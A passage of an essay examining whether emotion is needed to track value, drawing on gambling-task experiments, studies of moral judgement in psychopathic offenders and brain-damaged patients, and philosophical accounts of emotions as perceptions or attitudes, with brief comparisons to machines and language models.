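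These players had normal emotions, as far as anyone knew, and many of them still went back to a deck that loses money overall. This matters for the reliability claim because real decisions can have the same pattern. A surgical technique that goes smoothly nine times and cripples the tenth patient resembles deck B, and a surgeon who has used it eight times may feel very comfortable with it. The experiments don't show whether the students' preference came from feeling or from careless counting, but they do show that people with both emotions and plenty of experience can still make this mistake.

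### Pooling the results

*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 experiments on healthy players. Across 15 studies with 1,147 players in all, the correlation between anticipatory sweating, measured by skin conductance, and performance was r = .22. Differences in sweating therefore statistically accounted for about 5 per cent (.22 squared) of the differences in how well people played.

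Simonovic and colleagues also compared sweating before the bad decks with sweating before the good ones, as the hypothesis requires. Only eight studies allowed this comparison, and the effect was small (r = .10). Two of the eight, with 12 students each, reported very large effects, while most of the others found little or nothing. They suspect publication bias, since studies that found no difference may not have been published.

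They rated the studies as good overall but criticised their methods. None of the 20 reported working out in advance how many players it needed to detect an effect. Half altered the game or described their procedure too briefly, and the studies measured sweat over different lengths of time. One study of 445 people accounts for two-thirds of the weight in the comparison between decks.

Another experiment has a similar limitation. In *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders*, Merchán-Clavellino, Salguero-Alcañiz and colleagues (2019) let 29 people play without a time limit. Those who sweated more before the bad decks took an average of 56 cards from the good ones, against 49 for the rest. Sweating may have helped them, but they may equally have sweated because they already knew which decks were bad. Measuring more players in the same way would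 not settle which came first.

### When less emotion earned more

In 2005 the Iowa group helped to show that patients like these can do better than healthy people. Baba Shiv, George Loewenstein, Bechara and the Damasios gave each participant $20 and 20 rounds in which to keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. Participants lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails.

The expected value of a bet is the sum of its possible payouts, each multiplied by its probability. Here that is ½ × $0 + ½ × $2.50 = $1.25. Since the bet costs $1, it gains 25 cents on average. Someone who bets every time will finish with $25 on average, and has only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing with less than the original $20.

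Patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion bet in about 84 per cent of rounds, and healthy people in about 58 per cent. The patients finished with nearly $26 on average and the healthy players with about $23. Losing a coin toss did not change the odds of the next one, but healthy players often declined the next bet after a loss, while the patients mostly kept betting.

Every bet in the experiment was favourable, so a person who didn't mind losing would earn more than a cautious one without judging anything. The result therefore doesn't show that the patients were better judges of risk. If tails had paid only $1.50, each bet would have lost 25 cents on average, and someone who kept betting regardless would have done worst. To test whether the patients tracked the value of the bets, the experiment would have had to mix good bets with bad ones. It does show that a fear of losing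 can cost people money, and Bechara and colleagues accept that emotion sometimes leads to bad decisions.

### A damaged brain and a mind built without affect

Elliot had lost only part of his affect, and probably other abilities with it, so his case is an imperfect guide to how a machine without emotion would behave. Patients with his kind of damage still sweat when they win or lose, and they like winning enough to keep going back to the $100 decks. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has used a similar case to discuss what today's AI systems lack.

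He had also had ordinary emotions for more than 30 years before his operation, and had learned from them, and from other people, which partners to avoid and what his wife would mind. His good scores on social knowledge therefore don't show that a being could acquire such knowledge without ever having felt anything. The same damage also changes some moral judgements, so it is unclear how much he had kept.

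Elliot's failures are also a poor guide to whether a system built without affect could track what matters. The rest of his brain had developed to work with signals from the part he lost, and it had no substitute for them. A system designed without affect might use another mechanism to guide its choices.

The gambling task is easy for a program with nothing like a marker. It could take ten cards from each deck, work out the averages, and draw the remaining 60 cards from the two decks that had paid best. With the original decks of 40 cards, it would finish exactly $1,500 ahead, better than most people. It needs no hunches, because its programmer has already decided that dollars are good and that more of them is better. The players had been told the same thing, so the game tests how well people find out where to get something already defined as good, and hardly tests whether they can judge what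 is good. Elliot had no such measure of value given to him when he had to choose a business partner or a wife.

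## Moral judgement in people with reduced emotion (1995 to today)

Psychologists have asked how well people who feel little guilt, pity or fear can answer moral questions, which rarely have a measure as simple as the dollars in the gambling task. Such a person might be unable to *classify* acts, and so fail to tell cruelty from bad manners. He might classify them correctly but *weigh* them badly, treating a grave wrong as a small one. Or he might do both well and still not be *moved* by his judgement.

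### Two theories of moral judgement

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that when a person hears about an act, an intuition, a quick feeling of approval or disapproval, produces her verdict. On his account, she then looks for reasons to support it, mostly to persuade other people. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once, use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many people call this wrong because of the risk of pregnancy or emotional damage. When the interviewer points out that the story excludes both, they often say that it is wrong anyway but that they can't explain why. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many people didn't believe the pair would come to no harm, so their reasons may have been better than they seemed.

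Joshua Greene gives reasoning a larger role in moral judgement. He used two dilemmas already famous in philosophy. In one, you can flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would flip the switch but not push the man, though the numbers are the same. Greene calls cases like the footbridge "personal" and cases like the switch "impersonal". In 2001 he and his colleagues reported that personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion than impersonal ones did.

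On Greene's theory, an automatic aversion to harming the man competes with a slower calculation that five deaths are worse than one. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* lists some of the evidence. People with more working memory were more willing to sacrifice one person in personal dilemmas, an answer called *utilitarian* because it is based on the consequences. Giving people a second mental task slowed utilitarian answers but not refusals.

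Haidt's view implies that people with blunted emotions should go wrong on a wide range of moral questions, whereas Greene's implies that they should differ from others mainly where an emotional aversion conflicts with saving more people.

### Cruelty and pyjamas

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotion, little guilt or empathy, and impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Clinicians usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist, which they score from interviews and official records. Psychopathic traits tend to appear early in life, so people with psychopathy, unlike Elliot, did not have decades of ordinary guilt and sympathy to learn from.

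Researchers first tested people with reduced emotion using a method from child psychology. Elliot Turiel developed it in the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. An interviewer describes one child hitting another and asks whether it is wrong, whether it would be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another school, then asks the same questions about wearing pyjamas to class. By the age of four, most children say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, usually explaining that it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine with permission.

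In 1995 James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The others answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopathic offenders treated the two kinds of act alike. Several philosophers concluded that psychopathic people lack normal moral concepts. Neil Levy argued that for them, hurting somebody is no more wrong than double-parking, so they should be blamed less or not at all.

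Levy notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that the psychopathic offenders tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, no matter who permitted them. This was unexpected, because someone who thought of hitting as mere rule-breaking should have said it would be fine once the rule was gone. Blair suggested that the prisoners wanted to show they had learned society's rules.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 offenders a list of acts and told them that half would be wrong even without a rule against them and half were wrong only because of a rule. This removed the advantage of putting every act in the first group, because half of those answers would be incorrect. The offenders sorted most of the acts correctly, and their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

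Levy objects that the instructions gave the offenders too much help. Once they knew how many acts belonged in each group, they could have ranked hitting as worse than chewing gum without seeing any difference in kind. Intelligence also explained much of the performance, and offenders with more pronounced emotional deficits sorted the acts less well. Emotion may therefore still contribute something to classifying, though this result falls far short of the failure that Blair reported.

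The test may not be a good measure of moral understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which normal children no longer distinguished moral from conventional offences when researchers chose examples that seemed equally serious. But Bonard (2021), in *Émotions et sensibilité aux valeurs*, still cites Blair's result as evidence that psychopathic people tend not to grasp the distinction.

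Other tests show only small differences. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some used dilemmas like Greene's, and others asked people to rank reasons, such as those for and against stealing a drug to save a dying wife. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was r = .14, so psychopathy statistically accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was .16 for dilemmas and a statistically non-significant .10 for ranking reasons. It was .18 in published studies and only .03 in unpublished ones.

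The correlations behind this average varied widely, from −.41 to .67 in individual samples. *Rational, emotional, or both*, a study of 60 offenders, offers one explanation. Different components of psychopathy predicted opposite answers to the dilemmas, so a total score can obscure both effects. Fewer than one in ten of the people in the meta-analysis were prisoners or psychiatric patients, and most of the rest had only filled in a questionnaire about their own traits. Marshall and colleagues also counted willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of a moral deficit, which a utilitarian would dispute.

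### Knowing and not caring

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, attributed psychopathic people's behaviour to indifference rather than an inability to tell right from wrong. They gave 21 of Greene's dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than personal harm, and their judgements did not differ significantly. In a separate stress test, only the psychopathic men showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol.

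The study had only 14 psychopathic participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Eleven of the personal dilemmas involved harming one person to benefit others. In eight of these, the psychopathic men were more willing than the other groups to do the harm, and in four of those eight the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. A later study of 48 prisoners, which Marshall and colleagues include, found a correlation of .33 between psychopathy and utilitarian answers.

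Cima and colleagues also asked "Would you do it?", which is a slightly different question from whether it would be right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues asked 102 students both questions in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013). Psychopathic traits were related to what the students said they would do but not to what they judged acceptable. This supports the idea that people with such traits know what is right but don't care, and does so more directly than the Dutch study, although students with a few callous traits may be poor stand-ins for violent offenders.

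Some philosophers, called *internalists*, follow Hume in thinking that moral judgements motivate us by themselves, so nobody can make one and be wholly unmoved by it. They say that a man who calls cruelty wrong but feels no pull against it is only reporting what other people call wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Victor Kumar takes a middle position and says that psychopathic people make "proto moral judgments". More experiments will not settle what counts as a judgement, but if the man's reports change in the right way when the facts change, he is tracking what is wrong whether or not they are judgements.

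### Smothering the baby and poisoning the coffee

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that Elliot lost, changes some moral verdicts more clearly. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Antonio Damasio and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with this damage, 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The three groups gave similar answers to impersonal dilemmas, and all three rejected personal harm that was plainly selfish. But the six patients with ventromedial damage were more willing to harm someone directly to save a larger number, for example by smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers would not find a group of hidden villagers.

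Other researchers have found the same pattern. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, these patients also decide faster than other people and sweat less while considering these dilemmas. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links similar answers to alexithymia, difficulty identifying one's own feelings.

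*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found the reverse in patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is needed for memory and for imagining scenes. These patients refused to harm the one person more often than healthy people did, and their skin conductance showed more emotional arousal. The results from the two groups of patients fit Greene's theory well, but they fit the broad version of Haidt's less well because the ventromedial patients gave normal answers to most of the questions.

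The patients' answers to the baby dilemma are nevertheless little evidence of whether they had lost track of what matters. Thoughtful people disagree about the right answer, and someone who would smother the baby may be responding to something important, the number of villagers who would survive, or may simply mind killing less than other people do. Guy Kahane and colleagues (2015) found that people who accept such sacrifices are not generally more concerned for the greater good, for instance in how much they would give to distant strangers.

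Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, used a better test. In one of Liane Young's standard stories, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. The story has four versions:

| Grace thinks the powder is | It is really | The friend | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|---|
| sugar | sugar | is fine | harmless |
| poison | sugar | is fine | failed attempt |
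| sugar | poison | dies | accident |
| poison | poison | dies | murder |

Nobody is hurt in either of the first two versions, which differ only in what Grace believes she is doing. Most people therefore find the failed attempt much worse. The patients judged failed attempts, including attempted murder, more permissible than other people did.

This is stronger evidence of lost tracking than the baby dilemma, because the outcome stays the same while the intention changes, and nearly everybody agrees that intention is important. Courts punish attempted murder severely, and even a strict utilitarian, who might see no harm in a cup of sweet coffee, has good reason to worry about someone who tries to poison her friends. The patients' answers to the baby dilemma might reflect a different view of what matters most, but it is hard to think of a respectable moral view on which attempted murder is minor.

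It is less certain that missing emotion explains the leniency. MIT News reports that the patients could not summon a normal emotional response. But *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* suggests that they may have trouble using any information beyond what is in front of them, which would include another person's intention. In that case, their difficulty would be as much with imagination as with emotion.

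All these patients had grown up with intact brains. Young hoped to test people whose brains were damaged early in life, and Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues later did so in *Arrested Development* (2014). Patients with early damage were more likely than those injured as adults to accept harm to others that benefited only themselves. This suggests that emotion may be more important for learning moral values than for applying them later, though early damage could also disrupt much else that a child needs for learning.

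### Bad smells and bitter drinks

Researchers have also tested whether emotion affects moral verdicts by inducing emotion unrelated to the case. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised students to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, such as "often". The students then condemned wrongdoing more harshly if the description contained their word. Some even disapproved of Dan, a student representative who had only chosen discussion topics that would interest people. In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues reported harsher verdicts from some people who sat near a foul smell or at a filthy desk.

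If these effects were large, they would support Haidt's view that feeling drives moral judgement. They would also count against the reliability claim, since the smell of a room has no bearing on what somebody else has done.

The effects of irrelevant disgust on moral judgement do not seem to be large. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 published and unpublished tests of whether such disgust makes moral judgements harsher. The average effect was d = 0.11, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 53 per cent of the time. There were signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01.

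The effect had looked strongest when researchers used tastes and smells. In one taste experiment, 57 students drank something bitter, something sweet or water, and those given the bitter drink judged more harshly. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in 11 samples with a total of 1,137 people. The pooled effects were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one further analysis, the bitter group judged more harshly than the water group, but not more harshly than the sweet group.

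These results weaken one argument for the causal claim but do not refute the claim itself. People may be able to set aside disgust at a drink because it is not about Dan or anyone else in the stories. Anger at a cruel act is about that act and could still influence how they judge it. The results slightly strengthen the reliability claim, because people's moral verdicts seem fairly resistant to at least this kind of irrelevant feeling.

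### How much other people's suffering counts

Reduced emotion therefore leaves classifying fairly intact, but it appears to affect weighing more. Marshall and colleagues also pooled studies, with 4,294 participants, that asked which concerns are relevant to deciding whether something is wrong. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (r = −.26), fairness (r = −.17), purity and authority, and the difference for harm was not reliably larger than the others. These correlations are modest, but the one for harm is nearly twice as large as the overall correlation for dilemmas and reasoning. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, studied 222 offenders and found that the more psychopathic ones showed less support for preventing harm and for fairness.

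Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found something similar with accidents, which psychopathic offenders judged more permissible than other offenders did when they caused harm. *Unfair offers, unfair offenders* links this to a weak emotional response to the victim's suffering. The psychopathic offenders were not obviously wrong, since Grace is hardly to blame for her friend's death if someone else filled the sugar bowl with poison. Other people's distress at the death may lead them to blame her too much.

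Failing to see what is bad about frightening people is harder to defend. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits affected judgements about causing others distress, which the standard dilemmas do not isolate. A person can work out from general knowledge that pushing a man off a bridge will kill him, but someone who is not much troubled by fear may find it harder to work out how bad it is to be threatened.

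Newer dilemmas can separate several reasons for the same answer. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues wrote versions in which the benefits of acting are sometimes larger than the harms and sometimes smaller, and in which a moral rule sometimes forbids the action and sometimes requires it. This lets them estimate how much someone responds to consequences, responds to rules, or simply prefers to do nothing. In their 2017 experiments, people with more psychopathic traits responded less to both rules and consequences. If they had been coldly calculating outcomes, they would have responded to the consequences at least as much as anyone else. So the utilitarian answers that some psychopathic people give to the footbridge dilemma probably come more from indifference than from weighing the consequences.

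*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a follow-up that asked some participants whether they found each action acceptable and others whether society would. Psychopathy was related both to people's own standards and to their understanding of society's. People high in psychopathy may therefore have partly impaired knowledge of social standards, even if most of the difference in their behaviour has other causes.

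Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who helped find that offenders could sort moral from conventional wrongs, describes psychopathy as a disorder of moral *appreciation* in The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* That seems more accurate than calling it ignorance or simple indifference. Of the three abilities, being moved appears to suffer most, as the offenders' lives suggest. Weighing suffers somewhat, especially where another person's pain or fear is at stake. But people with psychopathy still get angry, enjoy things and dislike being hurt, so they had some affect of their own to go by when they learned what harm is.

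## Whether emotions perceive value: the philosophical dispute since 2000

A woman on a footpath meets a large, loose dog that stands stiffly, growls and shows its teeth. She is afraid, and her fear is fitting because the dog really is dangerous. Philosophers disagree about how her fear is related to the danger. It might be how she finds out about the danger, or it might be a reaction to a danger she has already noticed. If it is a reaction, someone who never felt fear could notice the danger too. The studies of patients and offenders cannot settle this, because the people in them had all felt a good deal of emotion during their lives.

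### Four accounts of one fear

In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Martha Nussbaum revived the Stoic view that emotions are judgements of value, but rejected the Stoics' claim that these judgements are false. On her account, the woman's fear is her judgement that the dog threatens something important to her own life. Her heart may pound, but the pounding is not what makes her state fear. Nussbaum's main example is her grief for her mother, which she identifies with accepting that a person of great importance to her is gone forever.

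Christine Tappolet, Sabine Döring, Robert Roberts and Jesse Prinz compare emotions with perceptions instead. In *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, Milona (2021) calls these views *perceptualism*. Its central claim is that emotional experiences essentially involve felt representations of value that are not beliefs. On this view, the woman sees that the dog is large, and through her fear she experiences it as dangerous.

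Perceptualists differ over how this works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tappolet thinks we experience the danger directly. Roberts thinks we see a thing in the light of what we care about, as a father sees a fire as dangerous because he wants his daughter to be safe. Prinz, who builds on James and Damasio, says the woman literally perceives her racing heart and other bodily changes. These represent danger because they have the function of indicating it.

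*In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?*, by Deonna and Teroni, rejects perceptualism, which they once defended. They say that a woman who fears a dog learns about it through sight and hearing, and that her fear is an attitude she takes towards what she sees and hears. She feels her whole body getting ready to run, freeze or fend the dog off. To explain how an attitude can be an evaluation, they compare believing that John speaks Swahili with supposing it. The content is the same, but the belief is correct only if John does speak Swahili, while the supposition requires only that he might. In the same way, they argue, the woman's fear is correct only if the dog is dangerous, even though the fear does not represent the danger.

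Jean Moritz Müller argued in 2017 that emotions are responses to values we are already aware of. The woman is afraid because the dog is dangerous, and she could not respond to that reason without first being aware of it. This resembles Mulligan's reading of Scheler, on which we feel a value before we react to it emotionally.

### Why the comparison with perception appeals

Suppose the woman passes the same dog the next day, now behind a strong fence. She knows it cannot reach her, but she is still afraid. If her fear is a judgement that she is in danger, she now believes both that she is in danger and that she isn't. Nussbaum accepts that people can hold such contradictory judgements. Perceptualists think this account attributes the wrong kind of irrationality to the woman. A straight stick half under water still looks bent to people who know it is straight, and they are not contradicting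 themselves.

Bennett Helm objects that this understates how irrational persistent fear is. Seeing the stick as bent is not irrational, but fearing a glass platform over the Grand Canyon while being sure that it is safe does seem somewhat irrational. Helm explains the difference by arguing that an emotion involves a kind of passive assent, which is why it moves us to act. The frightened visitor is already partly treating the platform as dangerous. A good theory therefore has to count the visitor as less irrational than a person with contradictory beliefs, but more irrational than a person who sees the stick as bent.

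Perceptualists also point out that babies and animals can be afraid. To judge that something is dangerous, one needs the concept of danger, and according to Deonna and Teroni, having that concept involves knowing something about when it applies and how it relates to other concepts. Perception requires much less, since we can see shades of red that we could neither name nor remember a minute later. Emotions may respond to equally fine differences in value. Nussbaum replies that the judgements she has in mind do not need language. But if any acceptance of how things seem counts as a judgement, it is no longer clear how her view differs from perceptualism.

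Neither of these arguments favours perceptualism over Deonna and Teroni's view. If fear does not represent danger, it cannot contradict a belief about danger, and a baby does not need the concept of danger to be afraid.

The argument about justification is more distinctive. Döring describes someone who feels indignant at the harsh punishment of a toddler, so the punishment seems unjust to them. She compares this with seeing a cat on a mat. Seeing the cat is normally a good reason to believe it is there. If emotions work the same way, indignation is a reason to believe that the punishment is unjust, though other evidence may outweigh it. This would explain how people come to know about values without inferring each one from others they already know.

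### Asking for reasons

Michael Brady's main objection is that emotions, unlike perceptions, need reasons. A friend can ask the woman why she is afraid and expect an answer such as "It was growling", or he can tell her she had no reason to be afraid. It would be odd to ask in the same sense why a tomato looks red to her. On this view, the growling is her evidence of danger, and her fear needs support from that evidence as much as any belief does.

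Brady adds that emotions would otherwise justify themselves. Fear is appropriate when there is danger, so if being afraid were evidence of danger, the woman could cite her fear as evidence that it was appropriate.

Poellner replies that we also ask people to explain their more complicated perceptions, such as why a chord sounds dissonant to them or why they see a smile as false, and "I could see it" does not settle the question. The falseness of a smile depends on many simpler features of the face, and we want to know whether the person has noticed them correctly. Malice and danger also depend on simpler features, so it is not surprising that we ask people to explain their emotions too. This seems a good reply to the point about asking for reasons, although Poellner admits that our senses are usually reliable and that we are right to be more cautious about our emotions.

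His reply to the point about self-justification is less satisfying. He says that only a fitting emotion gives us any reason to believe in the value it seems to reveal. That avoids the circle, but the woman often cannot tell from her fear alone whether it is fitting, and so whether it has given her a reason.

Milona describes a blunter reply, that strictly speaking nobody has reasons for an emotion. On this view, the woman has reasons for the beliefs and choices that affect her fear, such as her belief that the dog is loose. Milona accepts that this departs from how people normally talk, which may count against the reply. He also cites Müller's point that Deonna and Teroni face the same objection, because they too say that we apprehend values through emotions.

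Müller's own view fits everyday talk best, since it treats the danger as the woman's reason for being afraid. But it requires her to be aware of the danger before she feels afraid. Jonathan Mitchell objected in 2019 that philosophers had not found a convincing candidate for this prior awareness. Someone who jumps back in terror from a speeding car does not seem to notice the danger first. Defenders of the view reply that the awareness may come too fast to notice. Afterwards, she can imagine the car moving more slowly or further away, and may work out which of its features set off her terror. But this does not show that she was aware of those features as dangerous before she felt anything.

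### Beeps and feelings

Another difficulty is explaining why a particular feeling should represent a particular value. Prinz compares emotions to car radar detectors. A detector's beep represents police radar because radar reliably sets it off and the manufacturer designed the detector to work that way. The beep does not have to resemble radar.

*The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* objects that emotions are not arbitrary like this. A beep could just as well have meant that there was no radar nearby, whereas disgust seems a very unnatural way to experience beauty. The paper argues that what the feelings make us do cannot explain this mismatch, even though disgust drives us away from things and beauty attracts us. Creatures unlike us could feel something like our disgust at beautiful things and yet be drawn towards them, and the feeling would still seem to suit beauty badly.

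Some philosophers deny that such creatures are possible, because they think an unpleasant feeling is partly an urge to make something stop. The paper replies that the feeling can occur without the urge, as when readers pity Anna Karenina without being moved to help her. It also considers whether feelings might represent values iconically, somewhat as pictures represent their subjects. That would make the link between feelings and values less arbitrary, but it is hard to say what about sadness resembles a loss.

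The answer affects how much a person without feelings would miss. If Prinz is right, any state that danger reliably sets off, and that has the function of indicating danger, could represent it as well as fear does. If feelings are naturally suited to the values they represent, such a state would leave something out. Even then, *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* points out that people can represent a value without any bodily change, as they do whenever they merely believe it is there.

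### Knowing about value from an armchair

We usually have to encounter a thing to perceive it, but we can often learn about value just by thinking. Someone who has never seen anyone read a friend's diary can still work out that it would be wrong. Rationalists say this kind of knowledge comes from the intellect, and it is hard to explain with a theory that models our knowledge of value on eyesight.

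*Armchair Evaluative Knowledge and Sentimental Perceptualism* defends perceptualism by appealing to the emotions that imagined cases arouse, such as the indignation I may feel at once when I imagine a friend reading my diary. The paper argues that emotions get their evaluative content partly from their biological function of responding to real values, and extends this account to emotions about imagined cases. It also suggests why living through something can teach us more than reflecting on it, since contact with real values may change how we are disposed to feel.

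The answer works well for vivid cases, but some of what we know about value seems to come from comparison. Most people know that a flood that kills 2,000 people is worse than an otherwise similar one that kills 1,000, though they would feel much the same about both. A perceptualist can say that they first learned that one death is bad through emotion. But then inference would still play a large part in their knowledge of value, and a person without emotion might be able to make the same inferences.

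### Brady on emotion and attention

Brady still thinks emotions can help us learn about value. In *Emotional Insight* (2016), which summarises his 2013 book of the same name, he says that perceptualism both overstates and understates their importance. A driver who sees a car in the outside lane normally has no urge to check that it is there, but a walker who is frightened by a bull in a field wants to find out whether it is dangerous. Fear is never a sufficient reason by itself to believe that the bull is dangerous, but it can lead us to better reasons.

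Monteleone, in a review of *Emotional Insight*, describes the process in two stages. When the woman meets the dog, a fast and rough appraisal turns her attention to it and gets her ready to act. Her fear then keeps her attention on the dog's teeth, its stance and its distance from her, so she finds out whether her first reaction was right. Until she has looked, her fear can stand in for better reasons to believe that the dog is dangerous. Once she has seen the teeth and understood what makes the dog dangerous, her fear gives her no further reason to believe it.

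If all goes well, she ends up knowing that the dog is dangerous and understanding why. Brady thinks this understanding is more valuable than the knowledge alone, partly because a decent person needs to grasp why certain acts are wrong, and partly because understanding helps us regulate our emotions.

The search can easily go wrong, since a frightened or angry person tends to look for evidence that supports the emotion. *Emotional Insight* therefore says we need good habits of attention. Monteleone thinks this concedes that the motive to understand may come from the person rather than the emotion. His example is a dangerous driver who gets angry when someone honks at him. The anger holds the driver's attention, but he uses it to shift the blame.

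Monteleone's criticism seems right, and it suggests that a calm person who wanted to understand could search just as well, though she would still need something to start the search. A rule to check every dog might be enough, but it would not help with a danger nobody had thought to write a rule about. Curiosity would cover more cases, but it is usually a kind of affect too.

### The same dog without fear

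According to Nussbaum, a man who has never had any emotion cannot judge, when he meets the dog, that it threatens something of great importance to his own life, because that judgement would be fear. He might still know that it bites and that bites are bad for people. If he did make the full judgement, he would be afraid even if he felt nothing. Prégent (2026) would disagree, because on that account an emotion has to be felt.

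Perceptualists can give different answers. Mark Johnston holds that some values are available to us only through affect, as colours are available only through sight. If so, the man could have no first-hand knowledge of those values. Tappolet's claim that emotions give us reasons for beliefs about value does not by itself rule out other reasons.

On Deonna and Teroni's view, he could represent everything about the dog that the woman does, because fear adds nothing to the content. But he would not feel his body preparing to deal with a threat, and so would not experience the dog as dangerous. A creature that prepared to flee without feeling anything is a less clear case. Deonna and Teroni require the feeling, but Goldenberg and Gross (2026) do not, and might count such a creature as afraid.

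Müller's account seems to give the man without affect the best prospect of access to value, since it holds that we apprehend values before any emotion begins. But *Armchair Evaluative Knowledge and Sentimental Perceptualism* lists his work among views on which emotions respond to perception-like *feelings* of value. If the earlier awareness is itself a feeling, a man who lacked all affect would lack that too. The theory therefore supports his having access to value only if some of this awareness is unfelt.

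Even if people first come to know value through emotion, someone without emotion may be able to get the same knowledge by inference and from other people. Deonna and Teroni describe a hunter who sees a dim shape and hears heavy breathing while the gamekeeper tells her that a wild boar is about to attack. They say that her fear then lets her apprehend the boar's dangerousness. But she could also infer this from three premises: boars have tusks, tusks cause deep wounds, and deep wounds are bad for people. Only the last premise is a claim about value, and she could have learned it from others. A perceptualist will add that somebody must first have learned it by being hurt.

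Inference is harder when we cannot say what we are responding to. Poellner imagines being put off at a party by someone's devious insincerity without being able to identify what gives it away. Psychologists have found that posed expressions start and end more abruptly than spontaneous ones and are less symmetrical, so someone who never had the feeling could learn to look for those signs. But researchers can know which expressions are fake by asking people to pose them. An independent check on whether a remark was tactless is harder to find, and researchers would probably have to ask people who could feel the tactlessness.

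Asking other people is often sensible. In 1999 Karen Jones described a man called Peter who was bad at recognising sexism in people applying to join his shared house. The women he lived with were better at it, and he learned to take their word. Peter could gain knowledge this way, but Alison Hills argued in 2009 that moral testimony does not by itself give us moral understanding. She held that to understand why something is wrong, one must be able to explain it and reach the right conclusion in similar cases, whereas Peter might have to ask the women again about the next applicant.

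### Learning what a bereaved person needs

Ruth is 23 and has just started working for a funeral director. Nobody close to her has died, and she has never felt grief. Her colleagues tell her not to say to a widow that her husband had a good long life. They tell her to use his name, to write down anything important because people in shock forget it, and to phone the widow after three months, when most visitors have stopped coming.

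At first this is only a list, but it already lets her act better than many people who have grieved. A colleague who wanted company after his wife died may constantly visit every widow, including those who want to be left alone. Ruth has no grief of her own to project onto them, so she may be more likely to ask what they want.

Then a widow mentions that she is cancelling her husband's phone contract to save money. Nobody has told Ruth anything about phones, but a colleague once explained that families should not rush to clear out a dead person's clothes, because the clothes may still smell of him and the smell can't be recovered. If Ruth has understood this, she can infer that the widow might want to keep her husband's recorded greeting, and suggest saving it before the number is disconnected. If she has only memorised a rule about clothes, she will probably say nothing.

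A second widow says the same thing in the same flat voice, but her husband used to phone her from work to threaten her. She is relieved that he is dead and ashamed of her relief. Suggesting that she save his voice could be cruel. If Ruth knows about the threats, she can infer this too. Her response then changes with what is at stake and not with the tone of voice or the word "widow", so she has learned to track what matters to these women without ever feeling grief.

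Ruth may still miss things. Someone who has grieved might notice from the way the first widow holds the phone that the call to the company can wait, and might feel an urgent need to stop her. Ruth also doesn't know what grief is like, so she may underestimate how bad the third month can be, even if she can repeat what people have said about it. She can ask the widows to correct her, and over several years she could become very good at judging what they need.

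Ruth's knowledge of grief comes from people who have grieved and who told her colleagues what had helped and what had hurt, as a language model's comes from what such people wrote. But Ruth has also been homesick, and once lost a letter she could not replace, so when a colleague tells her that the clothes still smell of him, she has some idea why anyone would care. A person who had never felt anything could learn the same sentences, and might connect them well enough to mention the recorded greeting, but would have to take it entirely on trust that losing it was bad.

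## Feelings in medical, nursing and judicial judgement

Ruth, the funeral director's assistant, learned to judge what widows needed without ever having grieved. Since the 1920s, psychologists have been testing a related possibility by comparing experienced professionals with formulas, which have no feelings. Medical researchers have since asked doctors to record their gut feelings about patients, then checked what happened to those patients.

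### Formulas against clinicians

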